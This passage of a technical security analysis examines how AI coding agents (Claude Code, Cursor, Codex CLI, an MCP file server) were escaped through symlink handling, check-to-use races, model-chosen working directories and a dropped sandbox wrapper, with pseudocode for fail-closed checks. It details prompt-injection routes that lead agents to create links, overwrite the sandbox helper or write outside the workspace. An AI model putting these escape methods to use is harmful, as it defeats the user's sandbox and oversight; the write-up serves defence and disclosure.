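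One possible repair is a narrower error handler, like the one in a file server whose code appears on Glama. Only a "not found" error leads to the parent check, and any other error ends the request. The server refuses outside targets after the handler, where nothing can catch the refusal. This would have stopped Beber from reading `/etc/sudoers`, but it would not by itself stop a write through a dangling link, which requires one of the two safeguards for new files.

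### Cursor's fallback to the unresolved path

Before Cursor's agent wrote a file, it resolved the path to confirm that the target was in the workspace. If the path could not be resolved, versions before 3.0 used the original path and wrote without asking, according to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-50549. The original path of a symbolic link in the workspace is the link's own location, so it always looked safe, even if the link pointed outside the workspace.

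According to the MITRE record, resolution can fail because the link's target does not exist or because the path lacks read permission. In the second case, the target can be an existing file, which the agent then overwrites. Resolving a path and writing to a file need different permissions, so the check can fail even when the write succeeds. Ravia, who found the flaw, calls the result a write-only symlink.

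The Filesystem server's parent check would not have saved Cursor. The link sits in the workspace, so its parent folder passes.

In Cursor, an attacker could choose when a path lookup failed. This made a permissive fallback less harmless than it may seem to a programmer who thinks of failed lookups as accidents, caused by a disconnected drive or a recently deleted file. Ravia describes a prompt injection that gets the agent to create the link itself. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the workspace is writable and creating a link requires no permission on its target.

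Ravia targeted `cursorsandbox`, the helper program that applies the sandbox. Once the agent overwrote it through the link, later commands ran without restrictions. The same CVE number covers a Cursor link flaw that Wiz found.

The table compares the two products with a check that fails closed.

| Result of resolving the path | Filesystem server before the fix | Cursor before 3.0 | A check that fails closed |
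|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, target inside | Allowed | Allowed | Allow |
| Succeeds, target outside | Raised a refusal, then allowed the request if the link's parent folder was inside | Asked the user | Refuse, or ask the user |
| Fails | Allowed if the parent folder was inside | Treated the unresolved path as the target and wrote without asking | Refuse, unless the path has no entry on disk and the nearest existing folder resolves to a place inside |

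Failing closed does not mean giving up on new files. A function for the writing tool could look like this:

```
function path_for_writing(requested, root):
    a = make_absolute(requested)
    if the disk has an entry at a, link or not:
        t = canonical(a)
    else:
        p = nearest path above a that has an entry
        t = canonical(p) + the remaining names
    # if any step fails, refuse
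    if t is not inside canonical(root): refuse
    return t
```

For `tests/test_cart.py` in a project without a `tests` folder, the function resolves `/home/ana/shop` and appends `tests` and `test_cart.py`. For `ledger.txt`, it resolves the link, gets the accounts file and refuses the path. A dangling link has an entry on the disk, so the function tries to resolve it, fails and refuses the path. The same happens when somebody has removed read permission from the path. If the function returns a path, the tool has to open that path, using exclusive creation for a new file. The tool needs further protection against somebody changing a link after the check.

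Some legitimate requests will fail under this rule. For example, if Ana has a link to a settings file that she has deleted, the agent cannot recreate the file through the link. This seems a minor drawback, because the agent can report the error and Ana can delete the link or create the file herself.

### Deny rules and files with a second name

A deny rule has the reverse problem, since it must catch a forbidden file requested under a harmless name. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule in Claude Code consists of a tool's name and, optionally, a specifier in parentheses. Ana might use a deny rule to stop the agent from reading `.env`, a file in her project that holds passwords for the shop's database.

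Suppose the project also contains `sample.txt`, a link to `.env`. A rule that compares only names finds no match for `sample.txt`, so the agent reads the passwords. Even a perfect containment check would not prevent this, because the link and its target are both inside the workspace. The attacker also doesn't need to know where Ana's home folder is, because `.env` is in the same folder as the link and the link can refer to it by name alone.

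A missed match lets the request through, as it does in Cursor's protected-file check, so an error in resolving the path is dangerous. To fail closed, a program has to treat an unresolved path as a possible match and refuse the request, or at least ask the user.

A check that compares a requested path with a rule must resolve both paths, just as a containment check must resolve the allowed folder. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, so an unresolved rule for `/etc/passwd` would never match a request that resolves to `/private/etc/passwd`.

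Claude Code needed two fixes for symbolic links that bypassed deny rules. The first flaw, CVE-2025-59829, affected versions below 1.0.120, according to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2025). That version fixed it, and the advisory came out on October 3, 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) credits the report to the user vinai on HackerOne, a bug-reporting service.

The second vulnerability, CVE-2026-25724, became public on February 6, 2026. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected, including those that already had the first fix. Terra Security, a software security testing company, found the vulnerability, and its *The Industry Is Fixated on AI Finding Vulnerabilities* dates the disclosure to January 1.

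Terra Security's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface* describes how a researcher found that a symbolic link named `test.py` was enough to get past a deny rule. The researcher had noticed that many automated security testing tools were wrappers around Claude Code, running on the tester's own machine, and wondered what would happen if somebody pointed one at a malicious repository. An attacker could add a comment about a known vulnerable function to make the agent more likely to open `test.py`.

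The attack exploited a flaw in code, although Terra Security presents it as a new kind of attack that works through meaning instead. The deny rule was meant to apply whatever the model decided to open, and it failed because the program mishandled a symbolic link. Anthropic fixed the program. The comment does influence the model, and no ordinary program would open a file because a comment made it sound interesting. But an agent reviewing a whole repository might well open `test.py` without the comment.

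### Why one repair was not enough

Neither advisory explains why Claude Code needed a second repair, and the best clue is a change in wording. Before the first repair, Claude Code "failed to account for symlinks" when it checked deny rules. Before the second, it "failed to strictly enforce" the rules when it reached files through links, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) repeats this phrase. The word "strictly" suggests that some check for links existed by then but missed certain cases.

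The first repair may have covered one file tool but not another, or it may have resolved symbolic links in the requested path but not in the rule's path. A later release may also have undone the repair. The list of affected versions does not show which of these happened, because vendors often list every version before the fix without testing each one.

Outsiders can see little of how Claude Code was fixed. Miggo looked for the code change behind version 1.0.120 and could not find it. Claude Code's public repository has no tags for any 1.x version, and because the product is closed source, the search could not have gone much further. In an open-source project such as the Filesystem server, anyone can compare the old check with the new one and look for a case that both miss. Claude Code's users had to wait for another researcher to try a symbolic link, and the second advisory came four months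 after the first.

The University of Vermont guide recommends administrator-set deny rules for paths that Claude should never touch, and describes these rules as absolute because users cannot override them. The sandbox does not cover the built-in Read tool, so for that tool only the program's own handling of links enforces such a rule.

### What each flaw allowed

| Flaw | Reading | Writing | What the attacker must already control |
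|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53109, Filesystem server | Any file the server's account can read | Any file the server's account can write | A link where the server accepts paths, and some influence over the model's requests |
| CVE-2026-50549, Cursor | Not part of the flaw | Files outside the workspace, new or existing | Text that the agent reads |
| CVE-2025-59829, Claude Code | Files under a deny rule | Not demonstrated | A link to the denied file in a place the agent can access |
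| CVE-2026-25724, Claude Code | Files under a deny rule | Not demonstrated | The same, for example through a repository |

The official record of the first Claude Code flaw refers to "access", which could include editing, and its severity score includes a small effect on file integrity. The version 3.1 rating on CVELogic's *Claude Code* includes no effect on integrity. The description of the second flaw mentions only reading.

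An attacker also needs a way to create the link. The Filesystem server functions that Beber lists can read, write and list files and create folders, but none can create links. In Beber's demonstration, a low-privileged user created the link in a folder that the server accepted because of its prefix flaw, while Claude ran on the same machine for a more privileged user. A remote attacker would need a repository, a synced folder or another tool to deliver the link. In Cursor, the agent could create the link when instructed, so an attacker only had to plant text containing that instruction.

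The severity scores partly reflect this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the Cursor flaw at 9.3 on CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 on CVSS 3. CISA marked that flaw as one attackers could automate, but did not mark either Claude Code flaw that way. For the Filesystem server flaw, GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 9.6 on CVSS 3.1, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 7.3 on CVSS 4.0. Both list 2025.7.1 as a fixed version.

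Published severity scores differ most for CVE-2026-25724. MITRE's record gives it a low score of 2.3 under CVSS 4.0, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25724*, an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, gives it a high score of 7.5. The low score rates the loss of confidentiality as minor, which is odd because the only files at stake are ones the user had marked as off limits. The high score rates the loss as serious but doesn't account for the fact that, after a file's contents have been read into the model's context, the attacker still has to get them off the machine.

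## Sandboxed commands and unsandboxed file tools acting together

Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands but not the file tools, and both work in the same project folder. A sandboxed command can therefore change the folder in a way that is harmless by itself but redirects a later edit by the file tools. Anthropic fixed two flaws of this kind in 2026. In both, the sandbox stopped the command from writing outside the workspace, but the redirected edit wrote there.

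A project's tests, build scripts and dependencies are often strangers' code, so it makes sense to run them under the kernel's limits. The file tools make edits that the permission rules or the user have allowed, which can include edits outside the workspace. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes this split between commands and file tools on every system where the sandbox runs: macOS, Linux and WSL2 (the Linux environment inside Windows).

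### A link made inside the sandbox and followed outside it

CVE-2026-39861, published on April 21, 2026, affects Claude Code before version 2.1.64. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's description. The sandbox did not stop commands from creating links to places outside the workspace, and Claude Code's own process later wrote through such links without asking the user. Suppose Ana has turned the sandbox on, and an attacker has influenced one of the commands that the agent runs:

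1. The sandboxed command creates `shop/docs`, a link to `/home/ana/private`. The kernel permits this, because the link itself is in a writable folder.
2. The command cannot write through the link. If it tries to change `docs/accounts.txt`, the kernel follows the link, finds that the file is outside the writable folders and refuses.
3. Later, the model calls a file tool to write to `docs/accounts.txt`. Claude Code treats the path as part of the workspace and shows no prompt.
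4. The kernel follows the link again, but this time for a process with Ana's full rights, so the write succeeds.

The file tool could not have made this write alone either, because Claude Code would have asked Ana first if the model had tried to write directly to `/home/ana/private/accounts.txt`.

Anthropic had already fixed the handling of links in deny rules twice, most recently in version 2.1.7. Those fixes concerned files that the user had forbidden, whereas this flaw affected the decision about whether a write needs a prompt. Different parts of the program may well make the two decisions, which could explain why the earlier fixes did not prevent this flaw.

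The advisory does not describe the repair. Anthropic could have made the sandbox block the creation of links that point outside it, but that would break ordinary tools. For example, a Python virtual environment, a folder of packages for one project, normally contains a link to an interpreter elsewhere on the disk. The restriction also would not stop links that arrive with a cloned repository. Resolving the path in the file tool before writing handles links from both sources, just as it fixes the static link-following flaws.

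The flaw mattered only to people who use the sandbox, which is off by default, because without it a command that Ana approves can write outside the workspace directly. It was most dangerous for users who trusted the sandbox enough to stop reviewing commands. If Ana turns on the sandbox and chooses Anthropic's auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands can run without a prompt, so she might never see the command that creates the link.

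GCVE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) lists a score of 7.7 from GitHub (CVSS 4.0) and the maximum score of 10.0 from the National Vulnerability Database (CVSS 3.1). GitHub's rating factors in conditions that must already hold on the target and some passive involvement by the user, while the database's rating includes neither. The maximum score seems hard to justify because the attack needs an optional feature, a successful prompt injection and a later edit to the right path.

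CISA had recorded no exploitation about 13 hours after publication, but that was too early to mean much. On June 9, the EPSS estimate was 0.17 percent.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the position of Claude Code's file tool a confused deputy. It has authority that another party lacks, and that party induces it to use the authority on their behalf. For example, a backup service may be able to read every file on a server. If an ordinary user can get the service to copy the payroll file into a folder the user can read, the user gains access without violating any permission, because the service is allowed to read the file and nobody checks whether the user is.

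In Claude Code, the file tool is the deputy, its authority is Ana's access to her own files, and the sandboxed command is the party without authority. The model calls the file tool, but the command arranges the folder, which determines what the model's path refers to. The command can also influence the path, because the model reads the command's output.

The model may therefore have done nothing wrong. The advisory for the April flaw says that reliable exploitation required prompt injection to get the sandboxed code to run. But an attacker who controls the repository has an easier way to run code in the sandbox. In *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, the security company CodeAnt AI's account of a later flaw, Jha describes a developer who asks Claude to run a project's tests and fix whatever fails. The attacker wrote the tests, and one of them reports that a file is missing. Claude then creates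 the file at the path in the error message. A model trained to ignore planted instructions would probably still do this, because creating a missing test file is an ordinary repair.

The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to make it act with the authority of whoever is behind the request. This is difficult when a model writes the tool call, because the path may come from the user's prompt, a test's error message or both, and the file tool receives only a string. An agent could avoid having to identify the source by giving every edit inside the workspace no more authority than a sandboxed command has. This requires a sandbox, because otherwise the agent has no lower level of privilege to drop to.

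### A path that changes after the check

Resolving the path before writing stops the attack with the `docs` link, because the link already exists when the file tool checks the path, but it does not stop an attack that creates the link between the check and the write. The second attack exploits a check-to-use race (also called time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU), in which a program checks something, another process changes it, and the program then acts on the old result.

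Suppose Ana's project has an ordinary folder named `reports`, and the model issues a request to write to `/home/ana/shop/reports/summary.txt`. T1 is the time of the check, and T2 is the time of the write.

| Time | Event | Where the path leads |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The file tool resolves the path and finds it inside the workspace | `/home/ana/shop/reports/summary.txt` |
| Between T1 and T2 | A sandboxed process puts a link to `/home/ana/private` in place of `reports` | `/home/ana/private/summary.txt` |
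| T2 | The file tool writes to the path it checked | `/home/ana/private/summary.txt` |

The answer at T1 was correct, but the kernel follows a path from the beginning each time a program uses it. At T2 it goes through `home`, `ana` and `shop` as before, but `reports` now leads to `private`.

Saving the canonical path at T1 and writing to it does not help here. Since `reports` was an ordinary folder at T1, the canonical path is the same string as the requested path and also leads to the new location. Saving it does defeat one form of the attack, in which the path already contains a link at T1 and the attacker later changes where that link points, because the saved path does not go through the link.

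Refusing links in the last part of the path is also not enough. In the example, `summary.txt` is never a link, and the change happens in a folder above it.

Such races can happen even though an agent usually makes one tool call after another, because a shell command can leave a process running in the background while a later edit takes place. Commands that start development servers do this on purpose. The background process stays inside the sandbox, but it can still rename folders in the workspace. The sandbox could hardly forbid this, because routine operations such as switching Git branches or rebuilding a project also replace files and folders.

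### The August 2026 repair in Claude Code

rulestack (2026), in *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect an*, identifies CVE-2026-88968 as a flaw on macOS through which code in the sandbox could send an edit outside the workspace. Anthropic's list of changes for version 2.1.251, released on August 28, points to a race. According to Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates*, a summary of that list, the Read, Write and Edit tools followed links that somebody had swapped into the working directory after the permission check.

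Jha reported the same kind of race in version 2.1.217 on macOS to Anthropic on July 22. Jha's account doesn't include a CVE number, but this is very probably CVE-2026-88968, because the tool, platform and dates closely match.

Jha studied the JavaScript inside Claude Code and found that the Edit tool worked in roughly this order:

```
function edit(path, text):
    resolve path; deny or ask if it is outside     # T1
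    resolve path again; stop if the result differs
    create any missing folders
    write text to path                            # T2
```

The second line of the function shows that Anthropic's programmers had thought about paths changing. Resolving the path twice catches a change between the two checks, which makes an attack harder. It cannot catch a change after the second check, and the program still had to create folders before it wrote the file. Moving the second check to just before the write would shorten this gap but not close it. The writing code also refused symlinks in the last part of the path, so the attack needed one higher up.

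Ishikawa's summary does not say whether Anthropic closed the remaining gap by opening files relative to a folder that is already open.

Jha's tests are more convincing than a single successful overwrite would have been, because they also establish what each side could do alone:

- Claude Code denied a direct edit to the outside file.
- The operating system refused a direct write by the sandboxed process.
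- With everything in place except the swap, the edit changed only a file inside the workspace.
- With the swap, the edit replaced the outside file, and Claude Code logged no denied permission.

The overwrite worked in three consecutive clean runs, but Jha used a scripted stand-in for the model. The tests therefore show what the program allowed, not how often Claude would have made the necessary edit. Jha tested only the Edit tool, but noticed the same order of steps in the Write tool. Anthropic's list of changes covers Edit, Write and Read, so the race may also have exposed the contents of outside files.

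In a further test, the overwritten file was source code in a neighbouring project. A development tool was watching that project for changes and immediately ran the new code outside the sandbox. Jha notes that automatic execution requires such a program. This is true of immediate execution, but an attacker who can wait could overwrite a shell startup file instead.

The April flaw and the August race produce the same result, but a correct check defeats only one of them:

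| | CVE-2026-39861 | CVE-2026-88968 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in | 2.1.64 | 2.1.251 |
| When the link appears | Any time before the file tool uses the path | After the file tool has checked the path |
| Need for precise timing | None mentioned in the advisory | The swap must fall between the check and the write |
| Effect of resolving the path once | Reveals the outside target | Gives an answer that is soon out of date |

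Anthropic scored Jha's report at 7.7 on CVSS 4.0, and every field has the same value as in GitHub's rating of the April flaw. The scores therefore don't reflect that the later flaw is harder to repair.

The race may also affect Linux. Jha tested only macOS and attributes the problem to how Claude Code divides authority there, but on Linux the file tools are also outside the sandbox and a sandboxed command can rearrange the workspace. Ishikawa does not mention a platform in the entry on the repair, so Linux users would be unwise to assume that older versions are safe.

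Anthropic responded fairly quickly, asking on July 23 for a realistic way a repository could trigger the race and accepting the report the next day. Version 2.1.251 came out 37 days after the first report.

That release also changed how Claude Code creates and reads back the files that hold the output of sandboxed commands, so that the commands can no longer redirect or replace those files. Here too, an unsandboxed program seems to have relied on paths that a sandboxed command could change, though these files belonged to the agent rather than to Ana's project.

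CraftedSignal's *openclaw 2026.4.21* describes a similar race in another agent, OpenClaw. In version 2026.4.21 and earlier, swapping a link could redirect writes outside the folder assigned to the sandbox.

### File tools inside the sandbox

Codex CLI, by contrast, puts its file tool under the same limits as shell commands. Vaughan, in *Configuration-Based Sandbox Escape*, writes that before version 0.39.0 the tool that applies the model's edits ran unsandboxed inside the main program, and links could let it bypass the path restrictions. OpenAI changed the tool to run as a separate sandboxed process.

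With this design, the file tool has no more authority than a sandboxed command. If a command replaces `reports` with a link to `private`, the edit follows the link and the kernel blocks it, just as it would block the command. The race also disappears, because the kernel checks access at the moment of the write instead of relying on an earlier check. An attacker could still redirect an edit to another file within the writable folders, but a sandboxed command could have changed that file anyway.

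Edits outside the workspace become more awkward. If Ana approves one, the program has to run it with wider limits or none, and the danger of a redirected path returns for that edit. This still seems the better arrangement, because the danger affects a few edits that a person has looked at instead of every edit in the project.

It depends on the sandbox being there whenever the agent starts a process. Codex builds a longer command around the model's command, which starts the sandbox and then runs the original inside it. This outer layer is the sandbox wrapper. In early 2026, one code path in Codex dropped the wrapper.

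The fault was in an optional feature that ran commands through a copy of the zsh shell named in the configuration. According to the code change that repaired it, *fix* (Bolin, 2026), Codex first put the command in its sandbox wrapper, but the zsh feature then rebuilt the command and sometimes ran it without the wrapper. When that happened, the command looked and worked the same, but the kernel no longer limited which files it could open.

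Bolin noticed the effect with `ps`, a program that lists running processes. The default macOS sandbox should block `ps` because it runs with its owner's privileges rather than those of the user who starts it. Before the fix, Codex ran `ps` normally when the zsh feature was on. After the fix, the sandbox blocked it.

The fix runs the command that was already prepared instead of building another. Bolin also tightened an automated test that tries to write to `/tmp`. Codex normally allows writes there, so the write could succeed even when the sandbox was working. The test now excludes temporary folders from the writable roots.

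OpenAI's release notes list the fix under version 0.106.0. Vaughan says the fault was discovered in that version, but it was the first version with the fix. The fault probably affected few users because the feature was optional.

Codex had a related gap, in which an approval meant to loosen one restriction on a command could remove all of them when the command ran again. In a follow-up change, OpenAI (2026) explains that the approval could record that a command should run again, but not which limits should still apply. This affected scripts belonging to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for the agent. A script that had declared no permissions could run again with no sandbox, and one that had declared some could lose the associated limits. The change attaches the sandbox settings to the approval so that they are still available when the command starts.

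## Sandbox roots set by the model

A sandbox can start properly and enforce every rule it is given, yet still leave the user's files exposed because one of the rules names the wrong folder. Codex CLI had a flaw of this kind in 2025, and Cursor had one until April 2026. Both programs let the model choose the folder a command would run in, then allowed the command to write there. The sandbox was still running in these cases, unlike when Codex dropped its sandbox wrapper and nothing limited the command.

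### How the agent builds a policy for each command

The kernel has no concept of a project, so the agent program has to translate "the workspace" into a list of absolute paths. It does this again for every command. docs.rs' *seatbelt.rs* shows how Codex used to do it on macOS. The file comes from another developer's offshoot of Codex, which kept the older code. In simplified form, it works like this:

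```
function run_in_sandbox(command, settings, cwd):
    roots = settings.extra_roots + cwd + temporary folders
    for each root in roots:
        r = canonical(root)
        allow writing under r, except in r/.git if it exists
    allow reading everywhere
    allow the network only if the settings permit it
    start command in cwd under these rules
```

`cwd` stands for "current working directory". The function uses it both as a writable root and as the folder where the command starts.

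The result is much the same on Linux. According to git.halfakop.ru's *codex-linux-sandbox*, a copy of part of the Codex repository from April 2026, Codex uses bubblewrap to make the whole disk read-only. It then mounts the writable roots on top and makes protected subfolders such as `.git` read-only again.

According to a reply in the forum thread *Agent Shell hangs/crashes on NFS workspaces due to hardcoded sandbox glob patterns*, Cursor's sandbox also searches the workspace before every command, which is slow in folders with tens of thousands of files. A user had complained that commands hung on a network drive.

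None of this preparation checks whether a sandbox root is the right folder. OpenAI says Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system's sandbox cannot enforce the chosen policy, but this does not detect a wrong root either.

### The flaw in Codex CLI

CVE-2025-59532 affected Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, Codex could treat a working directory generated by the model as the sandbox's writable root, even when that directory was outside the folder where the user started the session. OpenAI's advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) reproduces, credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the vulnerability.

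A model often has a good reason to choose the working directory. A large project may keep several programs in separate subfolders, and one program's tests may run only from its own subfolder. The tool call therefore needs a field for the directory, which the model fills in like any other argument.

Suppose Ana starts a session in `/home/ana/app` and has an older copy in `/home/ana/app-old`. She asks what has changed between them, and the model issues a command with `/home/ana` as its working directory so it can use short paths for both. In the old code, `/home/ana` becomes `cwd` and therefore a writable root. In version 0.39.0, the command still starts in `/home/ana`, but the writable root remains `/home/ana/app`.

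| Path | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/app/src/main.py` | Writable | Writable |
| `/home/ana/app/.git` | Writable | Read-only |
| `/home/ana/app-old/settings.ini` | Writable | Read-only |
| `/home/ana/.zshrc` | Writable | Read-only |
| `/tmp` | Writable | Writable |

The advisory does not mention `.git`, but the change in that row follows from the older code. Codex protected only the `.git` folder directly under each writable root. When the root moved up to `/home/ana`, the code looked for `/home/ana/.git` and left the project's own repository data unprotected.

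Even without an attacker, a careless cleanup step in the command could delete files in Ana's other projects. She would probably have had no warning, because Codex's standard mode runs commands that stay inside the sandbox without a prompt. An attacker who could influence the model would pick a more useful working directory, such as the top of the disk, and the sandbox would then have allowed writing wherever Ana's account could write. OpenAI's advisory describes the effect as arbitrary file writes and command execution, within the permissions of the Codex process.

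The same mistake could also make the sandbox too strict. If the model chose `/home/ana/app/src`, only that subfolder and the temporary folders were writable. A build that saved its results in `/home/ana/app/build` would then fail, and the user might well have blamed the build rather than the sandbox.

The sandbox still blocked network access. This fits the older code, where the network rule depends on the user's settings, not the working directory. A sandboxed command could therefore change files throughout Ana's home folder but could not send them anywhere. That protection might not have lasted, because a command planted in `.zshrc` would later run outside the sandbox with network access.

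### What the patch changed

Michael Bolin's patch of September 18, 2025, gave the two uses of `cwd` separate variables. His message, reproduced in *codex-linux-sandbox* (2025), explains that the functions for macOS and Linux had each taken a single `cwd`, although the command's folder and the sandbox's folder should be set independently. In the simplified version, the repair looks like this:

```
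function run_in_sandbox(command, settings, cwd, sandbox_cwd):
    roots = settings.extra_roots + sandbox_cwd + temporary folders
    ...
    start command in cwd under these rules
```

The model can still set `cwd`, but `sandbox_cwd` comes from the folder where the user started the session. According to the advisory, version 0.39.0 also resolves that folder to its canonical path. Users of the Codex extension for code editors needed version 0.4.12.

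OpenAI could instead have kept one variable and rejected any working directory outside the session root. That would have stopped the escape, but a command started in `src` would still have been unable to write to `build`. With two variables, the model can start a command wherever it needs to without affecting which files the command may change.

Bolin added a test to check that the sandbox distinguishes the two folders. The mistake would rarely have shown up in ordinary use, because the session root and the working directory are the same folder unless the model sets a different working directory.

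David Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, recalls that Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025. Windows users either approved nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions.

Codex's programmers continued to find places where the folder given in a request was easy to confuse with the sandbox's root. A March 2026 change, reproduced in *Agent IDE*, fixed a bug where one step used the request's folder and a later step used the sandbox's root. This bug could make folders read-only that should have been writable, but it did not allow an escape from the sandbox.

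In April, Bolin removed the entry for the current working directory from Codex's new permission rules, because there was also an entry for the project's roots and having both made it unclear which folder a rule referred to. Bolin's notes in the repository copy add that Codex still used the active working directory as the single implied project root, and that a later change should separate the two. The active working directory here is probably the session's own, which the user sets, so the notes don't mean the old flaw had returned.

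Resolving a root's path too early can also make shell commands and edits fail in that folder. Codex did this with symlinked roots, according to a change of April 10 in the history at git.halfakop.ru, and its permission checks no longer matched the paths that commands used. The fix keeps the original path for the checks and passes the resolved one to bubblewrap.

### The same error in Cursor

Cursor's tool for terminal commands has an optional `working_directory` parameter, which defaults to the project's root folder. Ravia found that if the model set this parameter, Cursor added the path to the sandbox's list of writable folders without checking it. The flaw, CVE-2026-50548, affected every version before 3.0, according to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026).

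An attacker first uses a prompt injection to get the model to run a command in the folder that holds `cursorsandbox`, the helper program that Ravia also targeted through the symbolic link flaw, CVE-2026-50549. The command can then replace the helper, which disables the sandbox for later commands. The operating system's permissions still apply, so replacing the helper would fail if Ana's account doesn't have permission to change the installed application. Her shell startup file would still be a target, since she can always write to it.

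Ravia's description suggests that Cursor added the folder chosen by the model to the existing list, whereas Codex used it in place of the session root. If so, Cursor's mistake was harder to notice, because every legitimate command would still have worked, while a Codex user could have seen a build fail in a subfolder.

The Codex advisory had been public for exactly five months when Ravia reported the Cursor flaw. Codex is open source, so anyone building a similar sandbox could have read the patch and looked for the same double use of a working directory. Searching by weakness type would not have connected the two flaws, because the Codex record uses CWE-20 (improper input validation) and the Cursor record uses CWE-22 (path traversal).

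GitHub also scored the two flaws differently, giving the Codex flaw 8.6 and the Cursor flaw 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. It rated the damage the same for both, but the Codex score assumes that the attacker already has limited privileges and that the user is passively involved, while the Cursor score assumes neither. Nothing in the two descriptions justifies this difference, since both attacks require the model to put a certain path in a tool call. The one documented difference is that Codex's network block held, which has no visible effect on the score because GitHub rated the loss of confidentiality as high for both.

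CISA recorded no exploitation of the Cursor flaw, but it made that note about 15 minutes after the record appeared.

### Cursor's rejection of the report

Cato AI Labs reported both flaws together. All dates below are in 2026. They come from Ravia's account, except for the official record's publication date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 19 | Cato reports the two flaws |
| February 23 | Cursor rejects both reports |
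| February 26 | Cato escalates to Cursor's security team, which reopens them |
| April 1 | Cursor confirms that version 3.0 will fix the working directory flaw |
| April 2 | Cursor releases version 3.0 |
| June 1 | Cursor confirms that version 3.0 also fixed the link flaw |
| June 5 | The flaws receive their CVE numbers |
| June 25 | The official record of the working directory flaw appears |
| July 1 | Ravia publishes the findings |

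Cursor's stated reason, that its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, makes sense for malicious servers. Such a server often has full access to the machine already, so it doesn't need to trick the model into escaping a sandbox. A vendor can reasonably decline to treat misuse by such a server as a flaw in its product.

But Ravia's report was about servers that were not malicious. According to Ravia, Cursor applied its exclusion even to standard integrations such as the official one for Linear, a service teams use to track tasks and bug reports. Such a server is working correctly when it passes on a bug report written by a stranger, so an attacker can control the text of the bug report without controlling the server. The same text could also reach the model through a web search, with no MCP server involved.

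Cursor evidently reversed its original rejection. The official record, based on Cursor's own advisory, describes an agent that sets `working_directory` to a sensitive location, with no user interaction beyond a harmless prompt. However, only Cato has described the rejection. SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws* relies on Cato's report and includes no comment from Cursor.

The fix came six weeks after the first report, which is fairly quick given the false start. The public record took another 12 weeks. In the meantime, anyone still using version 2 had no official notice that its sandbox could be escaped.

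### Folders that the user adds on purpose

Both flaws let the model decide which folders are writable, a decision that belongs to the user. Users often need to make more than one folder writable, since a task may involve two repositories or a shared library outside the project. Codex has several ways to specify a writable folder, and they differ in who controls them.

| How Codex gets the folder | Who controls it | Effect |
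|---|---|---|
| The session starts there | User | Writable |
| The `--add-dir` option, or `writable_roots` in the user's own settings | User | Writable in addition |
| The `/cd` command, since version 0.149.0 | User | Becomes the session's writable root |
| A settings file in the project | Repository | Codex reads the file only if the user has trusted the project |
| The working directory of a single command | Model | No effect on writing since version 0.39.0 |
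| A request for extra permissions | Model | Needs approval |

In May 2026, OpenAI began to separate writable folders by source in Codex's code. The older code had mixed a permission profile's reusable rules with the user's folders for the current session and the folders Codex needs for its own data. In an example included with the change, a profile lists two repositories and the user starts Codex in a third. All three are workspace roots, and the profile's rules apply to each, so `.git` and `.codex` can stay read-only in all of them.

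This is safer than making a common parent folder writable. According to OpenAI's documentation, the standard protection covers `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` directly under a writable root. If Ana adds `/home/ana` because she needs two projects inside it, the `.git` folders of those projects are one level too deep to be protected. She would then have given the agent the same write access that the 2025 flaw gave it by accident.

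On Linux, even a well-chosen root may lack some of this protection. To protect a missing folder, Bubblewrap must create a placeholder, and a placeholder named `.git` could change how Git finds repositories. Codex therefore skips its automatic protection for `.git` and `.agents` where they are missing, according to an April 27 change in the same history. It still protects a missing `.codex`, so that creating a project's first settings file requires approval.

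A user can also add a folder that is dangerous in itself. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* illustrates `writable_roots` with the `shims` folder of pyenv, a tool for switching between versions of Python. This is a poor example because the small programs in that folder run outside the sandbox when the user types `python`. OpenAI's page on permissions warns that other tools may later run files such as scripts and package manager hooks outside the sandbox.

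Codex CLI's `/cd` command lets a user move the writable root without restarting. Daniel Vaughan's *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (2026), an independent account of the August release, reports that Codex first checks the new folder against the session's permission profile, then makes the old folder read-only unless the user has declared it separately. The network rules don't change. The user types the command in the terminal, so it doesn't return control of the writable root to the model.

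Resuming an old session from a different folder raises a similar question. Cunningham, in *codex-rs*, describes a change that makes Codex prompt the user to choose which folder to use, then rebuild all the settings for that folder, including trust and the sandbox. Previously, Codex could change the working directory without updating the other settings.

### Folders that a repository or model can propose

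A repository can carry Codex settings in `.codex/config.toml`. Codex ignores the file unless the user has trusted the project. Even then it ignores certain keys, such as those that redirect credentials or change where Codex sends its requests to the model. OpenAI's list of ignored keys does not include the sandbox's writable roots, so a trusted repository can apparently make folders outside itself writable. A user who trusts a project before reading its settings file may therefore allow this without knowing it.

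Vaughan recommends declaring a large repository's folders as writable in the project's settings file, and puts them in a profile. This may not work, because OpenAI lists profiles among the keys that Codex ignores in project settings files.

Companies can impose stricter limits. An administrator can list the permission profiles that employees may select, and Codex denies every profile not on the list, including any that future versions add. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, users of the Copilot app can grant extra folders for each repository. These settings only describe the policy that the app requests, and a company's settings can make the actual policy stricter. The summary on the screen does not confirm that the sandbox is running.

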